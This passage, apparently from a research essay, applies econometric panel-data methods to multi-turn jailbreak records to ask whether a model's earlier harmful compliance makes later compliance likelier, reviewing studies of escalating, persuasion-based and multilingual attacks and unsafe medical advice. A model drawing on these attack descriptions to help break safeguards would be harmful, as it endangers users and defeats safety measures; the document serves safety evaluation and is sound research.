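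We have little reason to expect a language model to have the exact symmetry of Pólya's urn, so long records probably contain some information. But order effects show only that the chance of compliance changed. If the model became more likely to comply with every request as the conversation went on, for whatever reason, refusals would also come early. A record that stops at the first full success has no order to examine. With the urn just described, such a record would show a constant hazard of one half, exactly as if a yes had no effect.

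Changes to the request are more informative when they are made independently of the model's replies. Suppose a tester picks some conversations at random and softens the first request, so that it succeeds 75% of the time instead of 50%, but leaves the second request unchanged. In the Pólya urn, the additional early yeses make a later yes more likely, and the second request succeeds 58% of the time (3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3). In the mixture, it still succeeds 50% of the time. This comparison assumes that the softer wording doesn't itself affect the second reply, which is a strong assumption because the wording stays in the transcript.

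Repeating each request in fresh conversations separates the urn from the mixture. A tester could open 100 new conversations with the same request and count the yeses on the first turn. The urn starts each conversation with one ball of each colour, so about 96% of requests will get between 40 and 60 yeses. In the mixture, every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so only 21% will. A single request with 80 or more yeses would practically rule out the urn, which produces such a result less than once in a billion times, compared with about one request in five in the mixture.

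For language models, the first turns have already ruled out the pure urn, since compliance rates differ widely between requests when there is no earlier conversation. An earlier yes may still have an effect on top of those differences, and testing for it requires the second turn of the same conversations. For a request that follows the urn, about 50 of the 100 conversations begin with a yes, and 33 of those continue with another. Of the 50 that begin with a no, only 17 get a yes next. For a request with a fixed chance of 0.7, a yes comes next in 49 of the 70 conversations that begin with a yes and 21 of the 30 that begin with a no, which is 70% in both groups. The two groups are comparable if the user's second message is the same in both, because they contain the same request and only random sampling decided which conversations began with a yes.

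This comparison works poorly for requests the model usually refuses. If a request succeeds 2% of the time, 100 conversations will produce about two first yeses, too few to estimate how often another yes follows. The tester can instead write the earlier reply, putting a yes into some transcripts and a no into others. In the urn, the next reply would be a yes 67% of the time after a written yes and 33% of the time after a written no. In the mixture, it would be a yes 50% of the time after either. A written reply may not resemble anything the model would have produced, so these experiments need careful design.

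Labour economists cannot run the fresh-conversation test on a worker, because they would have to return the same woman to the start of her career a hundred times, with the same skills, savings and memory, and count how often she found work. Heckman had one seven-year history for each woman, and about two thirds of the women had worked either every year or not at all. No history in that group included both a year with work and a year without, so he had to compare different women and rely on a statistical model to account for the differences between them.

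## Which statistical methods work on recorded conversations?

Recorded conversations can show whether complying once makes a model more likely to comply again, but only if the analyst makes assumptions about how requests differ or how long the effect of a reply lasts. Economists have developed several sets of such assumptions since Heckman's study. The methods that assume least about how requests differ require conversations that continue after the model complies and repeat much the same request for several turns. Few recorded attacks do both.

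### The dynamic logit

Most of these methods start from an equation called the dynamic logit. It uses odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. A chance of 50% has odds of 1, and a chance of 20% has odds of 0.25. The equation gives the logarithm of the odds at each turn:

log-odds of a yes = a + γ × (previous reply) + β × (features of the current request)

The previous reply counts as 1 if it was a yes and 0 if it was a no. The request effect, a, is the unobserved heterogeneity, meaning every lasting influence on compliance in this conversation that the analyst can't see. The coefficient γ (gamma) measures state dependence. The features are measurable properties of the current request, such as its topic or severity, and β is their effect.

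Previous compliance multiplies the odds of complying again by e^γ. If γ is 0.69, the odds double, which raises a 50% chance to 67% but a 1% chance only to 2%.

Leaving out the request effect inflates the estimate of γ. In the earlier example, where a model grants half of all requests 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the second try succeeds 82% of the time after a yes and 18% of the time after a no. The odds of success differ by a factor of 21, so a regression without the request effect would estimate γ at about 3.0 when its true value is zero.

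### Why not estimate every request effect?

When each conversation has only a few replies, estimating a separate a for each one gives poor estimates, and their errors distort the estimate of γ. Collecting more conversations doesn't help because each one adds another unknown a. Economists call this the incidental parameters problem.

The distortion can be large even for a fair coin. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) consider three flips and ask what share of the flips that follow a head are heads. Six of the eight possible sequences contain such a flip. The share is 0 in THT, HTT and HTH, one half in HHT, and 1 in THH and HHH. The average over the six is 5/12, or 42%, rather than 50%, although the flips are independent.

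An analyst who calculates this share in each three-turn conversation and averages the results will make the same mistake. If every request has a 50% chance of success regardless of earlier replies, a yes will seem to be followed by another yes 42% of the time and by a no 58% of the time. A straight-line regression with a separate constant for each conversation is also biased. In three-turn conversations where one reply has no effect on the next, it gives a coefficient of −0.5 on the previous reply, as if a yes lowered the chance of another by 50 percentage points. With eleven turns, the coefficient is still −0.1. Miller and Sanjurjo connect their result with this bias in short panels, which Nickell analysed in 1981.

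The error comes from giving each sequence the same weight, even though HHH has two flips that follow a head and THT has only one. If we pool all the flips that follow a head, four out of eight are heads, which is the correct proportion for a fair coin. Pooling works here because every sequence comes from the same coin. When conversations contain different requests, pooling them brings back the differences that the separate comparisons were meant to remove, so an analyst can safely pool only conversations that repeat the same request.

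This bias has misled researchers before. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that basketball players don't have "hot hands" that make them more likely to score after a run of successful shots. They had compared each player's shots after a streak with his other shots. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, they found significant evidence of streaks in the same data. The bias can be large even in long sequences. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is only 35%.

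### Random effects and the start of the conversation

A random-effects model assumes that the request effects follow some distribution, often a bell curve or a small number of groups. It estimates the shape of that distribution together with γ, rather than estimating each a. For each conversation, the analyst calculates the probability of the recorded replies at every possible value of a, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common that value is.

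The result depends on the assumed distribution. If the real requests fall into a very easy group and a very resistant one, a bell curve will fit them badly, and the estimate of γ may wrongly include some of the persistence the curve fails to explain.

The first reply in a new conversation needs separate treatment because no reply precedes it. It depends only on a and the features of the request, so the analyst can model it by leaving out the γ term. It is sensible to give the first turn its own constant, because having no earlier reply is different from having an earlier refusal. If a chat product inserts notes from past conversations, however, those conversations may still affect the first reply.

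If the log was cut from the middle of a conversation, the first recorded reply already depends on a and on earlier replies that are missing from the log. Suppose again that half the requests are easy (90% chance of a yes) and half are resistant (10%), with no state dependence. Among conversations whose first recorded reply is a yes, 90% contain an easy request. An analyst who assumes that this group is still half easy and half resistant will expect the next reply to be a yes 50% of the time, but the actual rate will be 82%. The estimate of γ will then include at least part of this gap. This is the initial-conditions problem, and *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) explains why more conversations of the same length don't remove it. The data don't fully determine how the request effects are related to the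 first recorded reply, and a wrong assumption about this can seriously bias the estimate of γ.

Heckman's solution is to give the first recorded reply its own equation, with its own coefficients, and to let the unexplained part of that reply be correlated with the request effect. In 2005, Wooldridge proposed a simpler solution, which takes the first recorded reply as given and lets the distribution of a depend on that reply and on the features of the requests at every turn. In practice, this means adding the first reply to the regression as another predictor. Many researchers shorten the method by using each feature's average across turns instead of its value at each turn. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal warn in *Avoiding biased versions of Wooldridge's simple solution to the initial conditions problem* (2013) that a popular version of this shortcut can be severely biased.

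### Making the request effect cancel

Fixed-effects methods make no assumption about the distribution of a. They compare sequences of replies whose probabilities depend on a in the same way, so a cancels out.

Suppose a user makes the same request on four turns. Write 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and compare conversations that went 1,1,0,0 with ones that went 1,0,1,0. Let A stand for e^a and G for e^γ. After a no, the chance of a yes is A/(1 + A), and after a yes it is AG/(1 + AG). Given that the first reply was a yes, the probabilities of the remaining three replies are:

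1,0,0: AG/(1 + AG) × 1/(1 + AG) × 1/(1 + A)

0,1,0: 1/(1 + AG) × A/(1 + A) × 1/(1 + AG)

The two probabilities have the same denominator, because in both cases the model replies twice after a yes and once after a no. Their ratio is therefore AG/A = G = e^γ. It doesn't depend on the request effect, so it is the same for easy requests, resistant requests and any mixture of them.

If 60 conversations went 1,1,0,0 and 30 went 1,0,1,0, the estimate of e^γ is 2 and γ is 0.69. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about 0.25 to 1.13, so a previous yes multiplies the odds of another yes by between 1.3 and 3.1.

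Four-turn conversations contain three other useful pairs, each with the same first reply, the same last reply and the same number of yeses.

| Sequences compared | Expected ratio |
|---|---|
| 1,1,0,0 to 1,0,1,0 | e^γ |
| 0,0,1,1 to 0,1,0,1 | e^γ |
| 0,1,0,0 to 0,0,1,0 | 1 |
| 1,1,0,1 to 1,0,1,1 | 1 |

Only the number of times one yes directly follows another affects the ratio. If that number is the same in both sequences, the ratio is 1 for any value of γ, so the analyst can use such pairs as a check. If 0,0,1,0 is clearly more common than 0,1,0,0, something other than the previous reply is making the model more compliant as the conversation goes on.

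Honoré and Weidner (2020), in *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, trace this approach to Cox in 1958 and Chamberlain in 1985. They also show that it can't work with three turns, because with only two replies after the first, no comparison removes *a* unless γ is zero.

The method discards most of the data. Conversations that are all yeses or all noes have no counterpart for comparison, and a record that stops at the first full success never contains any of the sequences in the table. The method also detects only an effect of the most recent reply. In the Pólya urn, where every earlier reply counts equally, 1,1,0,0 and 1,0,1,0 are equally common, so the estimate of γ would be zero even though each reply changes the next. The method can also produce a positive γ when replies have no effect, because a mood or topic that lasts for two or three turns makes neighbouring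 replies alike.

### How large is the effect?

A developer probably wants to know how many percentage points an earlier yes adds to the chance of compliance. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that γ gives the direction of the average effect but almost no information about its size. Doubling the odds raises the chance of compliance a lot for requests that succeed about half the time, but very little for requests that almost never or almost always succeed.

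Many economists believed that fixed-effects methods couldn't recover the average effect, because they don't estimate the distribution of a. Aguirregabiria and Carro prove that four periods are enough. When the request doesn't change, the calculation is short. For any one request, the difference between the chance of a yes after a yes and after a no equals

(e^γ − 1) × (chance of a yes after a no) × (chance of a no after a yes)

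The chance of a yes after a no, multiplied by the chance of a no after a yes, is the probability that the replies switch twice in a row, whichever reply comes first. The average effect is therefore e^γ − 1 times the share of conversations whose first three replies are no, yes, no or yes, no, yes. If γ is 0.69, an earlier yes raises the chance of another yes by an average of 12 percentage points when 12% of conversations alternate like this, and by one point when 1% do.

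### When the requests change

In an escalating attack, the model is usually less likely to comply with the request at turn 3 than with the one at turn 2. This alone makes 1,1,0,0 more common than 1,0,1,0, because the model complies with the easier request in the first pattern and the harder one in the second. If the odds of compliance at turn 2 are twice those at turn 3, and turn 4 repeats turn 3, we should expect 60 conversations with the first pattern and 30 with the second even when γ is zero.

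For a to cancel, the requests at turns 3 and 4 must match, and for the ratio to equal e^γ, the request at turn 2 must match them too. Requests match if they have the same measured features, or at least if any differences don't affect compliance. Honoré and Kyriazidou developed this approach in 2000. Exact matches are rare for features that vary continuously, such as a severity score, so their method gives more weight to conversations in which the values are close. As a result, the estimate improves only slowly as the number of conversations grows.

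If the requests at turns 3 and 4 match but the one at turn 2 is easier, the analyst can use conversations that began with a no for comparison. The ratio of 0,1,0,0 to 0,0,1,0 reflects the same advantage for turn 2 but doesn't depend on γ. Suppose the counts are 60 to 30 after a first yes and 40 to 20 after a first no. Both ratios are 2, so the easier request explains the whole difference within each pair, and the estimate of γ is zero. This assumes that the easier wording multiplies the odds by the same amount in both groups.

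Honoré and Weidner found a way to avoid matching. They give each possible sequence of replies a weight that depends on γ, β and the features of the requests, and choose the weights so that, at the true values of γ and β, the weighted average is zero whatever the request effect is. For example, when the request is unchanged and the first reply is yes, one set gives a weight of e^γ to the continuation 0,1,0, a weight of 1 to 0,1,1, a weight of −1 to 1,0,0 and 1,0,1, and zero to the rest. The analyst then picks the γ and β that bring such averages closest to zero in the data. The method still needs at least three turns after the first, and the requests must not have depended on the model's replies.

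Newer versions can handle judges' labels with more than two values. *Dynamic Ordered Panel Logit Models* (2021) extends the method to outcomes with a natural order, such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) treats the outcomes as separate categories, so each kind of earlier reply can have its own effect on each kind of later one. An analyst could use this to test whether a partial answer raises the chance of a full one later.

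### Records that stop at the first success

When a record ends at the first full success, the analyst has to work with the hazard, the chance of success at each turn among conversations still without one. The usual model multiplies three terms:

hazard = frailty × baseline for that turn × effect of the current request's features

Statisticians call the request effect in a hazard model "frailty". Leaving it out makes the baseline hazard appear to fall faster, or rise more slowly, than it does.

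With one conversation per request and no measured features, we can't distinguish frailty from the baseline, since either can account for any fall in the hazard. Measured features can help. Suppose softer wording doubles the chance of success for every request at every turn. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 resistant requests, the normal wording succeeds 40% and 2% of the time, so the softer wording succeeds 80% and 4% of the time. At the first turn, the hazard is 42% with the softer wording and 21% with the normal one. At the second turn, the hazards are almost equal, at 17% and 16%, because most of the easy requests have already succeeded with the softer wording.

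If all requests were equally easy and the hazard fell for some other reason, softer wording would still double the hazard at the second turn. The shrinking difference is therefore evidence of frailty. But this assumes that softer wording always doubles the hazard and that attackers don't choose it based on how difficult a request is. The comparison would be invalid if attackers saved softer wording for resistant requests.

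Several conversations containing the same request provide better evidence. *Models for the Analysis of Labor Force Dynamics* lets the unobserved differences between workers be correlated across separate spells of employment or unemployment. A request that appears in several conversations is like a worker with several spells. In the same example with the normal wording, a request that succeeds at the first turn of one conversation has a 38% chance of succeeding at the first turn of another, compared with 16% for a request that fails at the first turn. If all requests were equally easy, both figures would be 21%.

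After removing frailty, the analyst still has to explain why the baseline rises or falls. The analyst can add a term for whether the language model has already given a partial answer or complied with an easier request. But easy requests are also more likely to draw partial answers, so the statistical model must let the same unobserved request effect influence both partial and full compliance. Otherwise, the new term will pick up frailty.

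### What can we say with fewer assumptions?

The dynamic logit assumes that log-odds convert to probabilities along a particular curve, and that an earlier yes changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, drops both assumptions and calculates a range of possible values for the effect instead of a single estimate.

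One approach is to define two possible outcomes for each person in each period, one that would follow a previous yes and one that would follow a previous no. We see only one of them. A person shows positive state dependence if they would have a yes after a yes and a no after a no.

Suppose a model complies with both of two successive requests in 40% of conversations, refuses both in 35%, complies and then refuses in 10%, and refuses and then complies in 15%. Conversations in which the reply changes can't show positive state dependence, because it would make the second reply match the first. In the other 75%, the second reply may have depended on the first in all of the conversations, some of them or none, so the share with positive state dependence is between 0% and 75%. More conversations won't narrow that range. Torgovitsky proves that data of this kind alone can never rule out either that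 there is no state dependence or that state dependence explains all the persistence.

Further assumptions narrow the range. One is stationarity, meaning that the mix of possible outcomes in the population stays the same from period to period. The overall share of yeses would then stay the same if earlier replies had no effect, so a change in that share is evidence of state dependence. Another assumption is that people who have just had a yes would still be at least as likely as the others to have one next if everyone were given the same previous outcome.

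Torgovitsky applied the method to 3,435 American men with a high school education, observed every four months between 2011 and 2013. Under weak assumptions, including stationarity, he estimated that state dependence accounted for at least 30 to 40% of the persistence in unemployment. The same data gave strong evidence against a stricter assumption, that all lasting differences between workers stay constant and everything else varies independently over time. A fixed-effects logit without features that change over time also relies on that assumption.

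Stationarity is harder to defend for attacks on language models. It clearly fails when the requests escalate. Even if a user repeats the same words, the transcript gets longer each time, which could change the model's response regardless of what it replied before.

### Mistakes by the judge

So far we have assumed that the labels are right. Keane and Sauer (2007), in *Implications of Classification Error for the Dynamics of Female Labor Supply*, show how much results can depend on that assumption. They reanalysed a 1999 study in which Hyslop asked why married American women who worked in one year were so likely to work in the next. Using data on 1,812 women, Hyslop estimated a coefficient of 1.04 on the previous year's employment and attributed 49% of the unexplained variation to permanent differences between women.

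Keane and Sauer used the same data but allowed for errors in women's recorded employment status. They estimated that only about 1.8% of the records were wrong, but the coefficient on past employment fell to 0.73 and the share of permanent differences rose to 78%. Hyslop's data had seemed consistent with the number of children and the husband's income being unrelated to a woman's unobserved inclination to work, but Keane and Sauer overwhelmingly rejected this once they accounted for the errors.

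A wrong label in the middle of a long run of yeses looks like two changes, from yes to no and back. This makes runs seem shorter than they are, so permanent differences look less important and the previous year's status appears to explain more of the remaining persistence.

Judges of language models have error rates far above 1.8%. The two judges in Larsen's study disagreed on about 11% of replies, so at least one was wrong on each of those replies. How such mistakes affect the estimate of γ depends on the method. If a request succeeds half the time at first and after a no, but two thirds of the time after a yes, γ is 0.69 and the expected ratio in the four-turn comparison is 2. If a judge mislabels a random 10% of replies, the expected ratio falls to 1.47 and the estimate of γ falls to 0.39. Random mistakes at a constant rate can therefore hide a real effect. They can't create a false one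 if the request doesn't change, because the ratio stays at 1 when γ is zero.

Mistakes that persist from one record to the next are more dangerous. In a version of their model without state dependence, Keane and Sauer estimated that a woman who wasn't working had a 6% chance of being wrongly recorded as working if she had been recorded as not working the year before, and a 25% chance if she had been recorded as working. A judge that reads the whole conversation could similarly label a borderline reply as compliance because the model complied a turn earlier, which would look exactly like state dependence. Judging each reply separately, as Jordan did, avoids this problem.

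An analyst can also treat the true label as unknown and estimate the error rates together with γ, as Keane and Sauer did. This requires a judge that is more likely to give a "yes" label to real compliance than to a refusal. A sample of replies carefully labelled by people would give a more direct estimate of the error rates.

### Attackers who read the replies

Most of the fixed-effects methods assume that earlier replies don't influence later requests, an assumption economists call strict exogeneity. It holds if the requests come from a fixed script, but fails if an attacker chooses each request after reading the last reply. In that case, the estimate of γ can be wrong.

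Suppose that neither earlier replies nor changes of wording affect compliance, so γ and β are both zero. An attacker always repeats a request that the model has refused, but repeats a successful one only half the time. The analyst keeps the conversations in which turns 3 and 4 contain the same request. Every 1,1,0,0 conversation qualifies because the model refused at turn 3, but only half of the 1,0,1,0 conversations qualify because the model complied at turn 3. The analyst will therefore find twice as many 1,1,0,0 conversations as 1,0,1,0 conversations and wrongly conclude that γ is 0.69.

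Requiring turn 2 to match as well solves this particular problem. Both sequences then contain one repetition after a yes and one after a no, so the attacker's habits cancel along with the request effect. This works as long as the decision to repeat depends only on the current request and the latest reply. But it may leave very little data, since attackers have little reason to repeat a request that has just succeeded. If they never do, neither sequence will appear in the matched records.

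Estimating the effect of the requests' features is harder. In *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Shin (2026) studies a dynamic logit in which a feature's next value depends on its current value and the latest outcome, in a way that may differ from person to person. Shin proves that conditioning on sequences, as in the four-turn method, can't identify the feature's effect β, however many periods the data cover. Without β, an analyst can't correct for differences between unmatched requests. Shin also shows that the method can identify β with an added restriction on either the feedback process or the initial conditions.

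Shin also reviews other ways to deal with feedback. Honoré and Lewbel (2002) need a variable that, given the other features, is unrelated to the request effect and to the random part of the outcome. In a conversation, this could be a wording change that a script makes at random. Arellano and Carrasco (2003) restrict how the unobserved differences relate to the history, and Pigini and Bartolucci (2022) assume a particular mathematical form for the feedback. Bonhomme and colleagues (2023) showed that without such assumptions, even a model with a single yes/no feature often has no unique answer. They later worked out which comparisons remain valid under feedback.

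If the attacker is a program, a researcher can rerun it on the same transcript and count how often it repeats the request. In the example above, it would do so half the time after a yes, so counting each matched 1,0,1,0 conversation twice would restore the correct ratio of 1. Researchers can't measure these chances directly for human attackers. All of these corrections also account only for features the analyst has measured. If a reply gives the attacker an idea for a more persuasive message, and the analyst records that message as the same kind of request, its success will still count towards γ.

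## What do recorded conversations show?

In recorded conversations, a model that has just given a prohibited answer is much more likely to give another one next. Giving in may itself make the model more likely to comply again (state dependence), or the model may have been more likely to comply in some conversations from the start (heterogeneity). The researchers who collected these records did not use the estimators that could separate the two explanations, and most of their results fit either one.

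### Unsafe answers tend to follow unsafe answers

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 scripted medical conversations. In each one, a user with a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says he will treat himself and asks about medication. In two more messages, he seeks the same help in another way, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe. All three messages were written in advance, so they could not be adapted to the model's replies. A judge model labelled a reply "unsafe" if it helped the user act on his plan, "leaky" if it gave relevant information without going that far, and "safe" otherwise.

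The table shows how often an unsafe reply came next, with all eight models pooled.

| Previous reply | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% (1,565 of 2,915) | 12% (143 of 1,182) |
| Leaky | 65% (20 of 31) | 37% (109 of 297) |
| Unsafe | 89% (936 of 1,054) | 74% (1,870 of 2,521) |

Some of this persistence comes from differences between models. Llama 4 Maverick gave an unsafe first reply in 55% of its conversations and Grok 4.3 in 15%. But within every model, the second reply was also unsafe more often when the first was unsafe. Grok's second reply was unsafe 50% of the time after an unsafe first reply and 22% of the time after a safe one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 98% and 89%.

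That leaves the differences between scenarios. Each model went through each scenario once, so no model gave both a safe and an unsafe first reply to the same scenario. We can only compare scenarios in which a model helped from the start with scenarios in which it didn't, and the first group would probably have produced more unsafe second replies even if the first reply had no effect. Jamil and Schmitt break down some of their results by medical condition, severity and type of request, but they don't adjust the transitions for the scenario. They say their evaluation does not identify the mechanism.

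The judge's errors may make the persistence look stronger than it is. The judge agreed with two physicians on 94% of 1,200 sampled replies, but it read each reply together with the conversation so far, so a mistake about one reply could carry over to the next.

### Most unsafe second replies came after a safe one

The share of unsafe replies rose from 26% at the first turn to 63% at the second, then fell to 53% at the third. Of the 2,521 unsafe second replies, 1,565 (62%) came after a safe first reply, so an earlier concession can't explain them.

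The change in the user's request is a more likely cause. After a safe first reply, 80% of second replies were unsafe when the user's next message appealed to what other people do, compared with 22% when it asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. Jamil and Schmitt did not assign these types of message to scenarios at random, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The refusal could also have made the model more or less likely to comply next, and testing that requires a randomised comparison.

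### What the order of the replies suggests

The published counts of complete three-turn sequences allow a partial check for state dependence. We can divide the number of conversations in which the second reply was unsafe and the third was safe by the number with the reverse pattern, separately for conversations with safe and unsafe first replies. If earlier replies have no effect, the two ratios should be equal, provided that the difference between the second and third messages multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by the same factor in every scenario.

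After an unsafe first reply, the ratio was 117 to 27, or 4.3. After a safe or leaky first reply, it was 534 to 225, or 2.4. State dependence in which an unsafe first reply makes an unsafe second reply more likely would produce a difference in this direction.

This is weak evidence. The smallest group contains only 27 conversations, and the difference disappears or reverses in three of the eight models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The assumption about the odds is also doubtful, because scenarios used different types of follow-up and some types worked far better than others. If scenarios that drew an unsafe first reply also tended to have a second message that was easier to comply with than the third, the ratios would differ without any state dependence.

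### Does one successful attack help with unrelated questions?

Yang and colleagues asked their unrelated follow-up questions whether or not the first attack had worked. They report that the follow-up succeeded after a failed first attack in about 9 to 11% of cases, averaged over fifteen models. They don't say whether this is a percentage of all follow-ups or only of those that came after a failed attack.

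Whether an earlier success seems to help a later attack can depend on what a reported percentage is a percentage of. One of the attack methods succeeded against Zephyr, a small open model, on 69% of first questions and 66% of follow-ups. The reported figure for success after failure is 24.8%. If that is a percentage of the follow-ups after failed attacks, then 85% of the follow-ups after successful attacks must have succeeded, and an earlier success seems to help a great deal. If it is a percentage of all follow-ups, the success rates are 79% after a failure and 60% after a success, so an earlier success seems to make the next one less likely.

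Even with clear denominators, the first attack's wording would still be in the transcript and could be what helps the second question.

Yang and colleagues also count the questions that failed when asked first but succeeded as follow-ups, which they call a "free lunch" for the attacker. On average, these made up 9 to 12% of all questions, depending on the attack. But the test drew 3,200 follow-ups from a set of 320 questions, so each question had about ten more chances to succeed. More attempts would produce such a gain even if the first answer made no difference. When they raised the number of follow-ups per first question from 10 to 200 on two models, the gain almost doubled.

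Their longer conversations have a similar problem. On two Llama 2 models, the success rate was 3 to 4% for the second question and 67 to 80% for the third, fourth and fifth. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model that has answered the second question is very likely to keep answering. This description suggests that the later rates cover only conversations in which the second question succeeded. If so, they come from the few conversations in which the attack text worked unusually well, and the jump from 4% to 78% would mostly be due to a change in which conversations the researchers counted.

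### A yes does not guarantee the next one

Models often go back to refusing. In the medical conversations, 26% of replies after an unsafe second reply were not unsafe, and 20% were fully safe. Grok 4.3 returned to a safe reply in 52% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9%.

The same pattern appears with harmful requests. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated attackers, including SEMA, which writes seven messages before the conversation starts and sends them all regardless of the replies. The paper scored SEMA both by whether any reply in the conversation was a success and by whether the last one was. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a standard set of harmful requests, 67.9% of conversations contained a success but only 43.4% ended with one. So at least 36% of the conversations with a success did not end with one. Across five models and two sets of requests,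 this share ranged from 11 to 36%.

In some of these conversations, the model may not have become less compliant. SEMA's messages change from turn to turn, so the last one may have been less effective than the one that worked. Judge errors also inflate the loss. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of refusals, 13% of conversations with seven refusals would appear to contain a success.

These later refusals also don't show that complying earlier has no effect. If complying once raised the chance of complying again from 40% to 70%, the model would still refuse 30% of the time. To measure the effect, we would need to know how often the same last message succeeds when the model has not complied before.

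### Turns before and after the first success

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to use persuasion techniques over five turns. Their training reward divided the score for a success by the turn number, so an early success was worth more. The trained attacker usually succeeded with its first message, and the median successful turn was the first for all four models. So in most of the successful conversations, the model had given no earlier reply that could have made it more compliant.

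The conversations continued after the first success. For one of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, about 87% of turns two to five came after the model had already complied. An analyst who pools all turns and compares replies after a yes with replies after a no will mostly be comparing easy requests with hard ones. The attacker's messages also change after the first success, because it is then following up on something that worked instead of searching for something that will. The pooled comparison would show strong persistence even if the model's replies had no effect on each other.

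Feng, Wu and colleagues recognised this problem and measured each persuasion technique's success only on turns where the attacker had not yet succeeded. They warn that the comparison still isn't causal, because the attacker chooses which technique to use and the requests that remain on later turns are harder.

We can calculate the hazard at each turn from their cumulative success rates over 543 requests per model.

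| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 34% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 67% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64% | 44% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 76% | 28% |

We would expect these steep falls if requests differ in difficulty, although the falls don't rule out state dependence. Mistral's hazard, however, rises between the first two turns, from 63% (343 successes out of 543) to 76% (about 151 out of 200). Fixed differences between requests can't produce a rise, and this one is too large to be chance.

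A full concession can't be the cause either, because the model had not yet complied in any of those 200 conversations. A partial answer could have raised the hazard, but so could a better second message, since the attacker read the first reply before writing it.

### How long until the first failure?

*Time-To-Inconsistency*, the survival analysis of wrong answers, covers nine models that answered 700 academic questions and then received up to eight follow-ups meant to sway them, such as appeals to expert opinion. It includes only conversations that began with a correct answer. It adjusts for the model, the subject area, four levels of difficulty, the length of each message and how far the meaning of the messages had shifted, but not for the individual question.

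In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, an abrupt shift in meaning from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard of inconsistency, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A larger total shift since the start of the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, which the paper interprets as a sign that models adapt as a conversation develops.

A large total shift could look protective because of selection alone, without helping the model. The total can only grow as a conversation continues, and a conversation has to go through several shifts without a wrong answer to build up a large total. The conversations that do so probably contain many questions the model knows well, and four levels of difficulty are too coarse to account for this. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the largest total shift as high-risk, with a median of 4.2 turns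 before the first wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

The fitted model can still be useful for prediction. A warning system based on it raised an alarm before the first wrong answer in 76% of the test conversations that went wrong, and gave a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. But the model can't show whether one wrong answer leads to another, because the analysis stops at the first.

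Talokar and colleagues control for task difficulty more closely, and their separate baseline hazards let them compare attacks in different languages on the same task. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English (a 95% confidence interval). For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. Task difficulty can't explain these results, since the researchers chose the languages and ran the same tasks in each.

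The same method could compare attacks that follow a concession with attacks that don't, if the records included both. Talokar and colleagues stop at the first attack plan that succeeds, so no plan in their data follows a successful one. Some of the failed plans, which could run to ten turns each, probably drew partial compliance, but the survival model doesn't include how close they came to succeeding.

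## How can an experiment isolate the effect of an earlier yes?

In an experiment, a researcher can change the model's earlier reply and leave everything else, including the next request, exactly the same. The effect to measure is the size of any state dependence:

effect = Pr(yes to the next request | earlier reply complied) − Pr(yes to the next request | earlier reply refused)

The result applies only to the kind of conversation tested. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) discuss experiments in which people talk to chatbots, and explain that randomising a message shows its effect only for the conversation histories after which the researcher randomised it. An effect found after one mild insult might be absent after five insults, or when the next request is about a different subject.

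### Adding a turn before the request

A cold request is one sent as the first message of a new conversation. Sending each one many times shows how often the model complies by default and which requests it sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. This baseline doesn't measure the effect of earlier replies, but most other comparisons depend on it.

Jordan put a real exchange before the request by letting each model answer a first message, keeping its reply in the transcript and then sending the same final request as in the cold conversations. The reply fits naturally into the transcript because the model wrote it. But the user's messages, the model's reply and the length of the conversation all differ from the cold conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier yes.

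Control turns can separate some of these changes. Besides opening with an inflated version of the final request or a harmless question on the same topic, Jordan tried opening with an inflated request on a different topic, which the models usually refused as well. Each inflated request opened the same number of conversations in the related and unrelated conditions, so the two conditions used the same opening messages and differed only in whether the opening message was an inflated version of the final request.

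A control like this can change the conclusion. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 complied with 31% of cold requests, 13% of requests that followed a related refusal, and 0.3% of requests that followed an unrelated refusal. A related refusal therefore lowered compliance relative to a cold request but raised it relative to an unrelated refusal. Jordan did not include a harmless question on an unrelated topic, so we can't tell how much of the drop to 0.3% came from the refusal and how much from the change of subject.

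All of these conditions compare conversations in which the user said different things. To measure the effect of the model's reply, the researcher has to keep the user's message the same and vary the reply.

### Cutting and replacing replies

An experiment can remove the influence of a model's earlier replies by deleting the conversation history. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), a study of chatbots in therapy-style interviews, did this in half of its 200 sessions. It asked the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous conversation or in a new conversation for each question. However, the reset removes the interviewer's earlier questions as well as the model's answers, and either could have affected later replies.

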